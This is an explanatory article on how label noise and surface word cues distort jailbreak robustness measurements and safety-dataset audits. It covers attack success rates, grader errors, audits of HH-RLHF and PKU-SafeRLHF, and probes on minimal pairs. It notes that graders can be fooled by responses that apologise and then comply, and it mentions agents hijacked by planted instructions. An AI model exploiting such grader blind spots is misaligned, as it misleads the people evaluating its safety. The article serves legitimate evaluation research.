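# Label noise and separability assumptions in adversarial safety datasets

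## What are safety labels, and where do they enter a robustness measurement?

A safety label records whether a piece of text is harmful. People and programs label both the requests sent to a language model and its responses. Developers use the labelled text to train models to decline harmful requests. Researchers use it to measure robustness, which is how well that training withstands deliberate attempts to get round it. The usual result is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attacks or harmful goals for which a grader (a person or program that checks the responses) labels a response harmful.

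An attack success rate (ASR) supports a conclusion about a model only under two assumptions, neither of which holds in general. The first is that the labels are correct. The second is that harmful and benign examples fall into two distinct groups, so that some rule could in principle separate them.

### From a harmful request to a success rate

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) laid out the standard procedure in three steps. Its definitions are still in use, though its measurements of particular models are now out of date.

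An evaluation starts from a list of harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 of them, guided by the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies. Suppose that one asks for help with making counterfeit money. In the first step an attack method turns the request into test cases, which are versions of it with altered wording or added text meant to make the model comply. In the second step the target model (the model under attack) receives each test case and writes a response. In the third step the grader compares each response with the original request and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The ASR is the average of these verdicts:

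ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the harmful request, the xᵢ are the N test cases made from it, f(xᵢ) is the target model's response to one of them, and c is the grader's verdict. Twenty-four successes in 100 test cases give an ASR of 24%. Many studies make several attempts at each request and count the request as a success if any attempt works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the ASR is then the share of requests that succeed, not the share of attempts.

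The grader, which many papers call the "judge", can be a keyword rule that looks for phrases of refusal, a trained classifier, a prompted language model or a person. Any grader needs a definition of success. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to, so a malicious program with a bug in it still counts. They chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its competence, and a stricter rule would label some of the same responses differently. They then trained a classifier to apply the rule and checked it against responses that people had labelled. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers want to know what an ideal adjudicator, or "oracle", would decide under a precise definition of undesirable behaviour, and that the grader is a substitute for that adjudicator, often a poor one.

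Labels enter the measurement through both the requests and the responses. Every request on the list is labelled "harmful", usually implicitly, and the grader labels every response. Mistakes in either set of labels change the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues found, in one published set of supposedly harmful prompts, a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it has done nothing wrong, yet the answer counts as a successful attack. Labels also enter through the data developers used to train the target model and the grader, and through the benign requests researchers use to check for over-refusal, which is refusing a request that is in fact benign.

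Labels are one of several sources of error in a robustness measurement. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) trace noise through the datasets, the attack algorithms and the evaluation of responses. Much of the noise they find in the attack algorithms comes from software details. Small samples add more noise. They calculate that with 150 prompts and 75 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. More prompts would narrow that interval but would not correct a grader that makes the same mistake on every tenth response.

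### One exchange, three labels

Safety datasets contain three main kinds of label. A prompt-harm label describes the request, a response-harm label describes what the model wrote, and a preference label identifies which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Training data usually stores preference labels as preference pairs, with one response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

In the counterfeiter example, the model replies with a bare refusal. A second candidate response also declines, but explains the legal penalties and how shopkeepers recognise forged notes. An annotator labels the prompt harmful and the bare refusal harmless. When asked which response is more helpful, the annotator picks the longer one, so the bare refusal is also labelled "rejected". All three labels in this exchange are correct.

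*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset built around this difference. Crowdworkers first labelled each question and answer as a pair, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. A dangerous question with a responsible answer therefore counts as safe. The crowdworkers then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Thorough instructions for making an illegal drug would rank near the top for helpfulness and near the bottom for harmlessness. In the larger version of the dataset, crowdworkers agreed on 82% of the safety labels but on only about 62% of the helpfulness preferences and 61% of the harmlessness preferences.

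A response-harm label also doesn't show whether the model refused. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a running program. A correct answer is harmless, and so is a refusal that mistakes the question for one about violence. Measuring over-refusal therefore requires a separate refusal label, which is why the WildGuard test set has one. Three annotators labelled each item, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. People find it easier to agree on whether a model refused than on whether its response is harmful, and an ASR usually depends on the judgement about harm.

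### Error, misuse and disagreement

Label noise is a mismatch between an example's label in the dataset and the label that the dataset's own definition calls for. People may also object to labels that follow the definition, but those labels are not noise, and more careful annotation would not remove the objections.

Plain errors occur when annotators misread the instructions or click the wrong button. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) describes a typical one. Many safety datasets show annotators a prompt and a response but allow only one safe-or-unsafe label. Even when told to judge only the response, some annotators judge the whole exchange and label a polite refusal of a harmful request "unsafe".

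Other label conflicts remain even when annotators are careful. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in the written policy (does a ban on offensive language cover quoting it in a lesson?) from real differences in what people consider harmful. They concede that the two are hard to separate, since clarifying a policy often means taking a side. Better annotator training addresses errors, and rewriting the policy addresses ambiguity, but differences in values require someone to decide whose view the label should express. The common practice of taking a majority vote hides both the disagreement and its cause.

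*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that both errors and legitimate disagreement were common when annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, a task unrelated to safety. Four annotators labelled 500 items and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their reason. Of 878 distinct labels, 749 passed this check, an average of 1.5 defensible labels per item. Preference data looks similar. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two general preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contain disagreement, and pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. Many public datasets keep only one label per item, so users cannot see the disagreement.

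A correct label can also mislead when someone uses it for a purpose it was not made for. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examined two popular preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two responses, and both may be harmful. In HH-RLHF, the paper found, "rejected" reflects lower helpfulness, and the rejected response is frequently the safer one. The paper describes PKU-SafeRLHF's labels as "effectively inverted". By the definition above, though, most of these labels need not be noise, and new annotators asked the same question could well produce them again. The labels mislead when a training method treats "chosen" as safe and "rejected" as unsafe.

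### Random noise and noise that follows the text

The pattern of label errors matters as much as their number. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes the usual models of label noise. In the simplest, random (or symmetric) noise, every label has the same probability δ of being wrong. In class-conditional noise, the probability depends on the true class, so harmful examples might be mislabeled more often than harmless ones. In instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the example, so the probability of observing label ỹ is P(ỹ | x, y), where x is the text and y is its true label.

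Safety labels very probably belong in the last category, because most labeling mistakes occur on borderline requests and evasive responses. This type of noise is harder to handle than random errors, which mostly blur a pattern. When errors cluster on one kind of text, a model can learn them. Islam and colleagues compared methods for learning from noisy labels on image and tabular data, and found that two popular methods failed under this type of noise in ways that they did not under another type at a comparable rate.

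### The four outcomes of grading

A grader's verdict is also a label, and it can be wrong in two directions. Take 100 invented responses, 20 of them truly harmful.

| | Grader's verdict: harmful | Grader's verdict: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly harmful** | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| **Truly harmless** | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 80 |
| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

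The measured ASR is 24%, while the true one is 20%. Four further numbers describe the grader:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful responses that it catches: 16/20 = 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes: 72/80 = 0.90.
- Precision is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are correct: 16/24, or about 0.67.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1: 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70.

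The grader is right on 88 responses out of 100, but a grader that called every response harmless would be right on 80. That second grader has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0, the value for a grader whose verdicts carry no information. A perfect grader has a J of 1.

Precision depends on the share of responses that are harmful as well as on the grader. Suppose the same grader checks 100 responses from a more robust model, and only 10 are harmful. It correctly flags 8 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. Precision drops to 8/17, or about 0.47, although sensitivity, specificity and J are unchanged, and the measured ASR is 17% against a true 10%. If a weak model gives 60 harmful responses out of 100, the grader correctly flags 48 and wrongly flags 4, so the measured ASR is 52% against a true 60%.

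Youden's J also appears in the theory of label noise. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates of a noisy label to sum to less than 1, because otherwise a learner gets no useful information about the truth from the label. J equals 1 minus that sum, so the requirement is that J be above 0. The rates in the table, 0.20 and 0.10, meet this requirement. When noise is instance-dependent, the requirement must hold for every example, and it can fail for some examples even when the average J is well above 0.

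Suppose the invented grader marks every response containing an apology as harmless, and ten of the 100 responses contain one. Six of these are real refusals, and the other four apologise and then comply. The grader marks all ten as harmless, so its J within this group is 0, and the four that comply are the only false negatives in the table. On the remaining 90 responses, J is about 0.89. A developer who trained the model to apologise more often before complying would lower the measured ASR without making the model safer. Mazeika and colleagues test graders on such responses, which open with a refusal and then comply.

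### Three senses of "separable"

The assumption that there are two distinct groups is harder to define precisely, because "separable" can refer to the wording of the examples, their meaning or a model's internal activations.

A dataset is separable by wording if a classifier that sees only the words can predict the label. This is often possible because of surface cues, which are words or phrases, such as "kill", that predict the label without deciding whether a request is harmful. Researchers can block this shortcut with minimal pairs, two examples that differ only in the part of the text that decides the label. Wu and Wei (2026) built such pairs in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. In one, the harmful request is for a home printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one is for a printer that makes passable stage money.

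Separability by activations is how well harmful and benign examples can be told apart using the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on those numbers and report its AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random harmful example above a random benign one (0.5 is chance). The result can differ a good deal from that of a classifier that uses only the words. For example, the XSTest prompt set includes alarming words in both its safe and unsafe classes. On it, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports 0.728 for the best words-only classifier and between 0.878 and 0.931 for probes.

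These figures depend on the model and the number of labels as well as on the dataset. Wu and Wei trained probes on seven sizes of one model family to tell true statements from false ones. With the same million labels for each model, the AUROC rose from 0.82 for the smallest to about 0.94 for the largest. With only a few dozen labels, the probes performed close to chance on every model.

Labels are separable by meaning if a full understanding of the text is enough to determine them. No AUROC can establish this, because a classifier can only reproduce the labels that someone supplied. Sometimes the text is not enough. Mazeika and colleagues mention a request to write encryption functions, which could come from a developer of security software or from a criminal preparing ransomware. The text is the same in both cases, so a model computes the same thing from it. They tried to filter such dual-use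 requests out of their benchmark and found them pervasive in earlier ones. Beyer and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in a prompt labeled benign. The prompt, from a public over-refusal dataset, asks for an email resembling a phishing attempt in order to understand the warning signs. The dataset counts refusal as a mistake, though some developers' guidelines may well forbid answering.

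## How often are the labels in public safety datasets wrong?

Published error rates for the main public safety datasets range from about 4% to more than 80%, mostly because auditors counted different things. Some counted labels that break the dataset's own definition, which is label noise in the strict sense. Others measured how often a label misleads people who read it differently, for example by taking "the safer of two responses" to mean "a safe response". This second kind of error rate can be very high even when the annotators did their job well.

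Four datasets have received most of the attention. Anthropic released HH-RLHF, which contains preference pairs, and a red-team collection, which contains transcripts, each with a harm rating, of people trying to provoke a model into harmful replies. Researchers at Peking University released BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Relative labels read as absolute ones

Kumar and colleagues report the largest numbers. They wanted preference pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, and started from 92,840 pairs: 43,452 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from the single-turn part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified every response as safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. It classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe.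 Only 10,931 pairs (11.8%) had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, and Kumar and colleagues released these as a dataset named PiKacHHU.

A pair's label is backwards only if the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, so these percentages don't mean that most of the labels are backwards. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many pairs fit that description, but the number can be calculated from the counts they do report if only the safety filter removed pairs.

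| Filter's verdict on the two responses | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe (backwards) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In HH-RLHF, the filter classified 12.8% of rejected responses and 6.6% of chosen responses as unsafe. In 8.0% of pairs, only the rejected response was classified as unsafe. It follows that both responses were classified as unsafe in 4.8% of pairs, and only the chosen response was in 1.8%.

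Backwards pairs are thus rare in both datasets. The typical PKU-SafeRLHF pair has two harmful responses, one less harmful than the other, and the typical HH-RLHF pair has two harmless responses that differ in some other way. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a senator's home address. The chosen reply is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. The preference is odd, but the chosen reply doesn't reveal the address, so a filter that checks one response at a time could reasonably pass both.

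The relative meaning of "chosen" explains the PKU-SafeRLHF result. For HH-RLHF, the explanation that "rejected" meant less helpful is only partly right, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the dataset by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024). HH-RLHF merges two collections. In the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful response. In the harmless part, they tried to draw out harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two responses, ignoring everything else. The explanation therefore fits only the helpful part, but it may still account for most of the result, because conversations about cooking or holidays tend to produce two harmless responses.

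The harmless part has the same problem as PKU-SafeRLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 of its preferred conversations to develop categories, then labelled a random tenth of the full set, about 4,200 conversations. In 11.8% of these, the model had refused or had explained why the request was harmful. This matches the PiKacHHU figure by coincidence. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had preferred them because the alternative was worse.

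The auditors labelled each conversation only once, so we don't know how often two readers would have agreed. A separate cleaning of HH-RLHF is consistent with the audit, though. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports removing 903 of the 2,307 pairs in the harmlessness subset (39%) as toxic, compared with 18 of 2,341 in the basic helpfulness subset.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 6.6% of chosen HH-RLHF responses that GPT-4o-mini classified as unsafe. If the harmless part makes up about 27% of the data, and 43.7% of its chosen responses are harmful, the overall share should be near 12%. The single-turn pairs may have a different mix, and the filter's policy may be narrower than what the auditors counted as harmful. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed some harmful responses, as it did in a human check described below.

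The labels may still be right as comparisons, since nothing in these audits shows that the crowdworkers often misjudged which of two responses was more harmful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, each response also has its own safe or unsafe label, which would prevent the misreading. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses those labels to drop every pair whose responses are both safe or both unsafe. Kumar and colleagues used a model instead, and they don't report how often its judgments matched the dataset's existing labels. Checking this would have taken little work, and it would have shown how much of the 82.2% reflects the relative meaning of "chosen" and how much reflects disagreement between GPT-4o-mini and the annotators.

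The paper also doesn't test whether filtering improves training, because all the methods it compares use the filtered pairs. The closest comparison is with a second corpus of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails. Two models trained on it in the standard way ranked 61% and 63% of held-out pairs correctly, against 86% and 89% for the same models on PiKacHHU. Kumar and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. They may be right, but the two corpora also differ in prompts, size and number of pairs per prompt.

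### Finding errors without relabelling everything

Rereading a whole dataset is expensive, and the teams that built these datasets did not do it. According to *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the BeaverTails project typically spot-checked about 10% of its annotations, while PKU-SafeRLHF used GPT-4 for a first inspection and people for a second. In the smaller release of BeaverTails, with 30,207 exchanges, Ji and colleagues gave each exchange to a single crowdworker, so no exchange has a second label to compare with the first. An auditor who wants an error rate for the whole dataset needs another way to find suspicious labels.

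One option is confident learning, a general machine learning method that flags an example when its label conflicts with a trained model's prediction. The auditor splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that no prediction comes from a model trained on that example's label. The auditor then flags an example labelled "harmless", for instance, if its predicted probability of being harmful is at least the average for examples labelled "harmful". *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) cites an earlier audit of ten test sets, which found that such label errors can change which model ranks first.

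The other method compares each example with its neighbours and needs no training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used it on all four safety datasets. Their procedure has four steps.

1. A ready-made sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. For each text, the program finds the nearest neighbours. It assumes that close neighbours have the same true label.
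3. It counts how often neighbouring labels agree across the whole dataset, and from these counts it estimates how many labels are wrong.
4. It ranks the examples in each class by how well the neighbours' labels support their own. If the estimate says that 300 of 5,000 "harmless" labels are wrong, it flags the 300 with the least support and can then replace their labels.

The third step looks like magic, since nobody has supplied a correct label. It works because errors break up agreement in a predictable way. Let p be the share of texts that are truly harmful, a the probability that a harmful text has the label "harmful", and b the probability that a harmless text has it. Take a text and its two nearest neighbours. If all three have the same true label, and the errors are independent, then

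P(one given text is labelled harmful) = p·a + (1 − p)·b

P(two given texts both are) = p·a² + (1 − p)·b²

P(all three are) = p·a³ + (1 − p)·b³

The auditor can count the three frequencies on the left and solve for the three unknowns, provided the labels are better than chance. Suppose half the texts are harmful. With perfect labels, all three frequencies are 50%. If annotators mislabel 10% of the harmful texts and 10% of the harmless ones, the frequencies are 50%, 41% and 36.5%. If the labels are coin flips, they are 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

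Zhu and colleagues obtained these results for the conversation datasets:

| Dataset | Labels the method changed | Harmless texts labelled harmful (estimate) | Harmful texts labelled harmless (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.46% | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Anthropic red-team | 12.36% | 17.4% | 18.7% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 15.11% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

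People usually cite the figures in the first column. The estimated error rates are higher, which is why Zhu and colleagues call their cleaning conservative.

The errors in the bottom row come mostly from how Zhu and colleagues converted HH-RLHF, rather than from annotators' mistakes. They split each pair into two conversations and labelled the preferred one harmless and the other harmful. As they point out, both conversations in a pair can be harmful, in which case the preferred one is wrongly labelled harmless. An error rate of 50% in both directions gives a Youden's J of 0, which means the labels carry no information. A small language model (BERT) that they trained on the raw labels reached 49.7% accuracy on held-out examples, about what guessing would give.

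The red-team figure has a similar weakness. Raters scored whole conversations, and Zhu and colleagues gave each exchange the rating of the conversation it came from. One of the "errors" they list is an exchange labelled "harmful" in which a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. The label presumably reflects what came later in the conversation. The red-team data also contains what look like plain mistakes. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023) reproduces a transcript in which the model gives instructions for an improvised weapon, yet the rating is near the harmless end of the scale. The instructions are muddled, so the rater may have thought they would not work, in which case the dispute is about whether a failed attempt to help counts as harm.

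The rows for BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF give the best available estimates of real label noise, because both datasets label the safety of each response on its own. By these estimates, between 4% and 15% of the labels are wrong. Kumar and colleagues reported 82.2% for PKU-SafeRLHF, which differs mainly because they audited the comparison between two responses instead of each response's own safety label.

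Even this range depends on two assumptions that fit safety data poorly. The first is that neighbouring texts share a true label. A sentence encoder groups texts largely by topic, so two answers to the same dangerous question can be close neighbours even if one complies and the other refuses. The second is that errors are independent of the text, at least within a group of similar texts. If annotators make the same mistake on a whole group, for example by marking every polite refusal unsafe, the neighbours all agree and the method flags nothing. The method is best at finding isolated errors, but many errors in safety labels are probably clustered.

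*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) extends the neighbour idea to preference pairs without splitting them. It measures how the probability that a language model assigns to the recorded preference changes after the model reads a similar pair, and flags pairs with an unusual change. In the HH-RLHF training split, this flagged 8,500 pairs, or 5.3%. Another model then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and confirmed a contradiction in 41% of cases. The audit counts 3,873 flawed records, about 2.4% of the split, ranging from unhelpful evasions to pairs where raters preferred a harmful instruction over a safe refusal. The PiKacHHU counts put backwards pairs like the latter at 1.8%, so two quite different methods both find a small minority of such pairs.

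### Labels that depend on the definition

Some labels become wrong when they are reused under a different definition, even though no annotator made a mistake. This happens most often when people move between labels for a prompt alone and labels for a prompt with its response. In BeaverTails, each label applies to a whole exchange, so the same prompt can appear in both a safe exchange and an unsafe one. While building their BeaverTails corpus, Kumar and colleagues found that 4,617 of 16,140 unique prompts had at least one safe and one unsafe answer. The true number is probably higher, because they had left out prompts that overlapped with their other data. A developer who used BeaverTails to train a filter for incoming requests would therefore have contradictory labels for at least 29% of the prompts.

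The confusion can also arise during annotation. Zhu and colleagues found a BeaverTails exchange labeled "unsafe" in which a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books and the assistant replies that this can't be done legally. The label is wrong under the BeaverTails definition because the answer poses no risk, though it would be correct under a definition that considered only the prompt.

Policies also differ in what they count as harm. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model argues that a response breaks a written policy, another defends the response, and a third gives a verdict. They examined cases where the verdict differed from the human label in existing benchmarks, notably HarmBench and JailJudge, and concluded that in several of them the system was right and the human labellers had missed a violation.

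One example from Suleymanov and colleagues is a JailJudge response that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The benchmark labels it "safe", but they call it unsafe because their policy forbids presenting false information as fact. An audit that applies an outside policy can't show whether the original label was an error, because that depends on whether the benchmark's own policy covered medical misinformation.

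Categories of harm cause similar trouble when researchers combine datasets. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merges nine safety datasets, some with overlapping categories under different names and others with no categories at all. It aligns them into 19 categories, reduces these to 15, and then relabels every example. One merge combines "violence and physical harm" with the BeaverTails category for violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. According to Ji and colleagues, who created BeaverTails, that category also covers detailed instructions for crimes that involve no physical force. Without relabelling, a guide to such a crime would have ended up under physical harm. A new label was accepted only when three models agreed on both the verdict and the category, which happened for 20,133 examples. The rest went to human annotators.

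The PiKacHHU filter's policy has four headings, while BeaverTails has 14 categories, including privacy violation, financial crime and animal abuse. Some of these may fall under the policy's "dangerous content" heading and others may not. A response that is harmful under BeaverTails but not covered by the filter's policy can pass as safe.

### Checking the cleaner

All of these cleaning methods replace some human judgements with a model's, or with a calculation that relies on a model. Liu argues that model-made labels need their own audit, because people and models make different kinds of mistakes and an auditor used to human mistakes may overlook a model's. The few published checks suggest he is right to worry.

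Zhu and colleagues compared their method with human judgement on Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments labelled for toxicity. In-house annotators reread 1,000 comments that the method had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They disagreed with the recorded label on 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the others. Labels on flagged comments were about twice as likely to be wrong, so the method is useful for deciding which comments people should reread. But because there are only two possible labels, automatically changing all 1,000 flagged labels would, by these annotators' judgement, correct 415 and make 585 wrong.

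The paper reports that the method caught 415 of 604 errors (68.71%) in a sample where half the comments were flagged. In the whole dataset, the method flagged only 4.82% of comments. If the sample's error rates hold there, flagged errors would make up about 2% of all comments and unflagged errors about 18%, so the method would catch roughly one error in ten. Many of these "errors" are probably real disagreements about what counts as toxic. A BERT classifier trained on the cleaned labels did match the in-house annotators better than one trained on the raw labels, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 53.9 compared with 47.3. But nine in ten of the sampled changes turned "non-toxic" into "toxic", and toxic comments are rare, so the classifier may simply have learned to flag more comments.

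Kumar and colleagues also checked GPT-4o-mini, but on different text. They took 200 responses that their models had given to three safety benchmarks, half of which GPT-4o-mini had classified as safe and half as unsafe. Two of the authors labelled them without seeing its verdicts. The final human labels agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 93% of responses, contradicting 13 of the 100 "safe" verdicts but only one of the 100 "unsafe" verdicts. A pair enters PiKacHHU only if the filter classifies its chosen response as safe, so the more common error can leave unsafe responses among those the model is trained to imitate.

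The 13% can't be applied directly to PiKacHHU because it depends on how common harmful responses are. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter catches 95% of harmful responses and passes 99% of harmless ones. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where it classified 82.2% of chosen responses as unsafe, about 24% of the chosen responses it passed would be harmful. In HH-RLHF the figure would be 0.3%, so contamination could differ greatly between the two halves of PiKacHHU.

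Agreement with human labels also depends on the model. When Kumar and colleagues gave four models the same 200 responses and instructions, agreement ranged from 82% to 93%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models in their experiments. If it mislabels some kind of harmful reply as safe, the filter can put that reply among the chosen responses, the trained model can learn to produce it, and the grader will count it as safe.

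A convincing human check of PiKacHHU would start with separate random samples of its pairs from each of the two source datasets. At least two people would read each pair, working from the written policy without seeing the filter's verdict or the original label, and they would report their agreement. The main result would be the share of kept pairs in which the chosen response really is safe and the rejected one unsafe. This takes a fair amount of reading. Finding 15 bad pairs in a sample of 300 would give an error rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%. The readers would also need to break the errors down by type of harm, because an average of 5% could hide a category in which half the pairs are wrong.

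For PKU-SafeRLHF, the readers could also check responses where the filter and the original safety label disagree. Unless they agree with the filter clearly more than half the time, replacing the original labels has added errors.

A check can also show that a filter works for one kind of label but fails for another. For *ATBench* (2026), a collection of recorded runs by AI agents, five team members reviewed every run that had passed through rules and model-based filters. They changed the safe or unsafe verdict on only 5 runs, but among the runs that stayed "unsafe", they made 165 corrections to the finer labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm.

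The readers would also need a sample of the discarded pairs. The filter removed 88% of the data and kept only pairs that GPT-4o-mini classified as a clear contrast between a safe and an unsafe response. It was most likely to remove borderline responses, and a dataset without them will look more cleanly divided into harmful and harmless than the original text.

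## Do public datasets separate harmful from benign requests by wording alone?

Many public datasets can be separated largely by wording alone. On every public safety dataset that Wu and Wei could score, a program that only counts words predicted the labels better than chance, and on some it was almost perfect. A filter, a probe or a refusing model can therefore do well on such data by reacting to words and phrases like "steal" or "without getting caught", so a good score is weak evidence that it can recognize harmful requests phrased in ordinary words.

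### Predicting labels from a bag of words

A bag-of-words classifier treats a text as an unordered collection of words. Wu and Wei used a common version that also counts two-word phrases and gives more weight to terms that few texts contain. The classifier learns from labelled examples which terms go with which label, then scores new examples. It can learn that "counterfeit" usually goes with the label "harmful", but it uses almost no information about sentence structure.

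Wu and Wei divided each dataset into five parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the others. They kept examples from the same conversation or template in the same part, because a classifier can otherwise score well by recognising near copies. *AgentDrift* (2026) illustrates how large that effect can be. It is a collection of recorded runs by AI agents, some of them hijacked by instructions planted in the data they read. A lookup ignored what the agent did and copied the most common label among training runs from the same simulated environment. It labelled 96.9% of the banking runs and 93.3% of the web runs correctly. Always guessing the more common label would have been right about 55.8% of the time.

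Wu and Wei examined 26 public datasets and could score 14 of them this way, with AUROCs ranging from 0.70 to 1.00. The other 12 had too few usable parts, so the result may not hold for them. The 26 datasets include online comments and prompt-injection data as well as requests to a chatbot.

Wu and Wei conclude that wording alone predicts the labels in all 14 datasets. This is fair for the datasets with the highest AUROC scores but somewhat overstates the result for those with the lowest, since a classifier with an AUROC of 0.70 still ranks a harmful example below a benign one three times in ten.

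People who want to build a weapon do tend to mention weapons, so real harmful requests must be partly predictable from their words. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a dataset is bad. The problem arises when the cues in a dataset are stronger than those in real use. Wu and Wei did not run the same test on a representative sample of real traffic, so the size of that gap is unknown. The evidence for the gap is indirect and comes from datasets built without the cues and from requests reworded to avoid them.

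### What changes with minimal pairs

Wu and Wei built harder data from requests in 31 public red-team sources. Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrote each request the way a real person might type it, then wrote a harmless version that kept as many of the words as possible. One harmful request is about how people get cash out of an account "they do not own", and the harmless version is about an account "they jointly own". Both contain the word "own", so that word alone can't be used to tell them apart. The median pair differs in seven words.

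Keeping cues out of half a million pairs was difficult. While Claude was writing, a program counted how often each word appeared on only one side of a pair. Once a word's surplus on one side reached 30 pairs, the program listed it for use on the other side. Even so, "never" had a surplus of 13,896 pairs on the harmful side, and "own" had a surplus of 14,815 on the harmless side. A later editing pass roughly halved both numbers. The remaining surplus of "never" is small, at about 1.4% of all pairs, but a single writer working from a single brief evidently leaves habits that a classifier could pick up.

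The new minimal pairs were much harder for probes to classify. With one probe design on a 7-billion-parameter model, 32 labels were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on 7 of the 14 public datasets. On the minimal pairs, the same probe and model needed about 920 labels for plain requests, and far more when identical text surrounded both requests in a pair.

| Labels needed for an AUROC of 0.90 | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
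|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
| Requests hidden in data that an agent reads | not reached | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Requests inside jailbreak text | not reached | not reached | 20,000 |

Wu and Wei stopped at a million labels, so "not reached" means that a million were not enough. A developer who planned a monitor from one of the seven easy datasets would expect to need a few dozen labels but would actually need almost thirty times as many, or far more if attackers wrap their requests. Model size also has a strong effect. A single telltale word should be about as easy to read from a small model as from a large one, so these labels probably depend on something that large models represent better.

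Minimal pairs may also misrepresent real traffic. Wu and Wei rejected any pair whose harmful side contained words such as "illegal", "hack" or "steal". Some people do use such words in harmful requests, so this data may be harder to classify than real traffic, while many public datasets are probably easier.

Small edits that remove surface cues can also add label noise. A check of each request on its own flagged 5.26% of Wu and Wei's pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, and Wu and Wei kept those pairs in the dataset. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found a bigger problem in a multilingual dataset made by replacing harmful terms in requests with harmless ones. Safety experts who spoke the languages made 600 judgements in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, often because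 the softened request still read as harmful. Refusing one of those disputed requests may not be a mistake, so Neuwinger and colleagues warn that over-refusal measured on these pairs may be overstated. Removing surface cues also doesn't help with dual-use requests, which can't be labelled from their text alone.

### What probes learn from ordinary datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes trained on the kind of data that most earlier studies had used, with benign prompts from general instruction datasets such as Alpaca and harmful prompts from safety benchmarks. The study used seven models from three families and trained a classifier on the activations at the last token of each prompt. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

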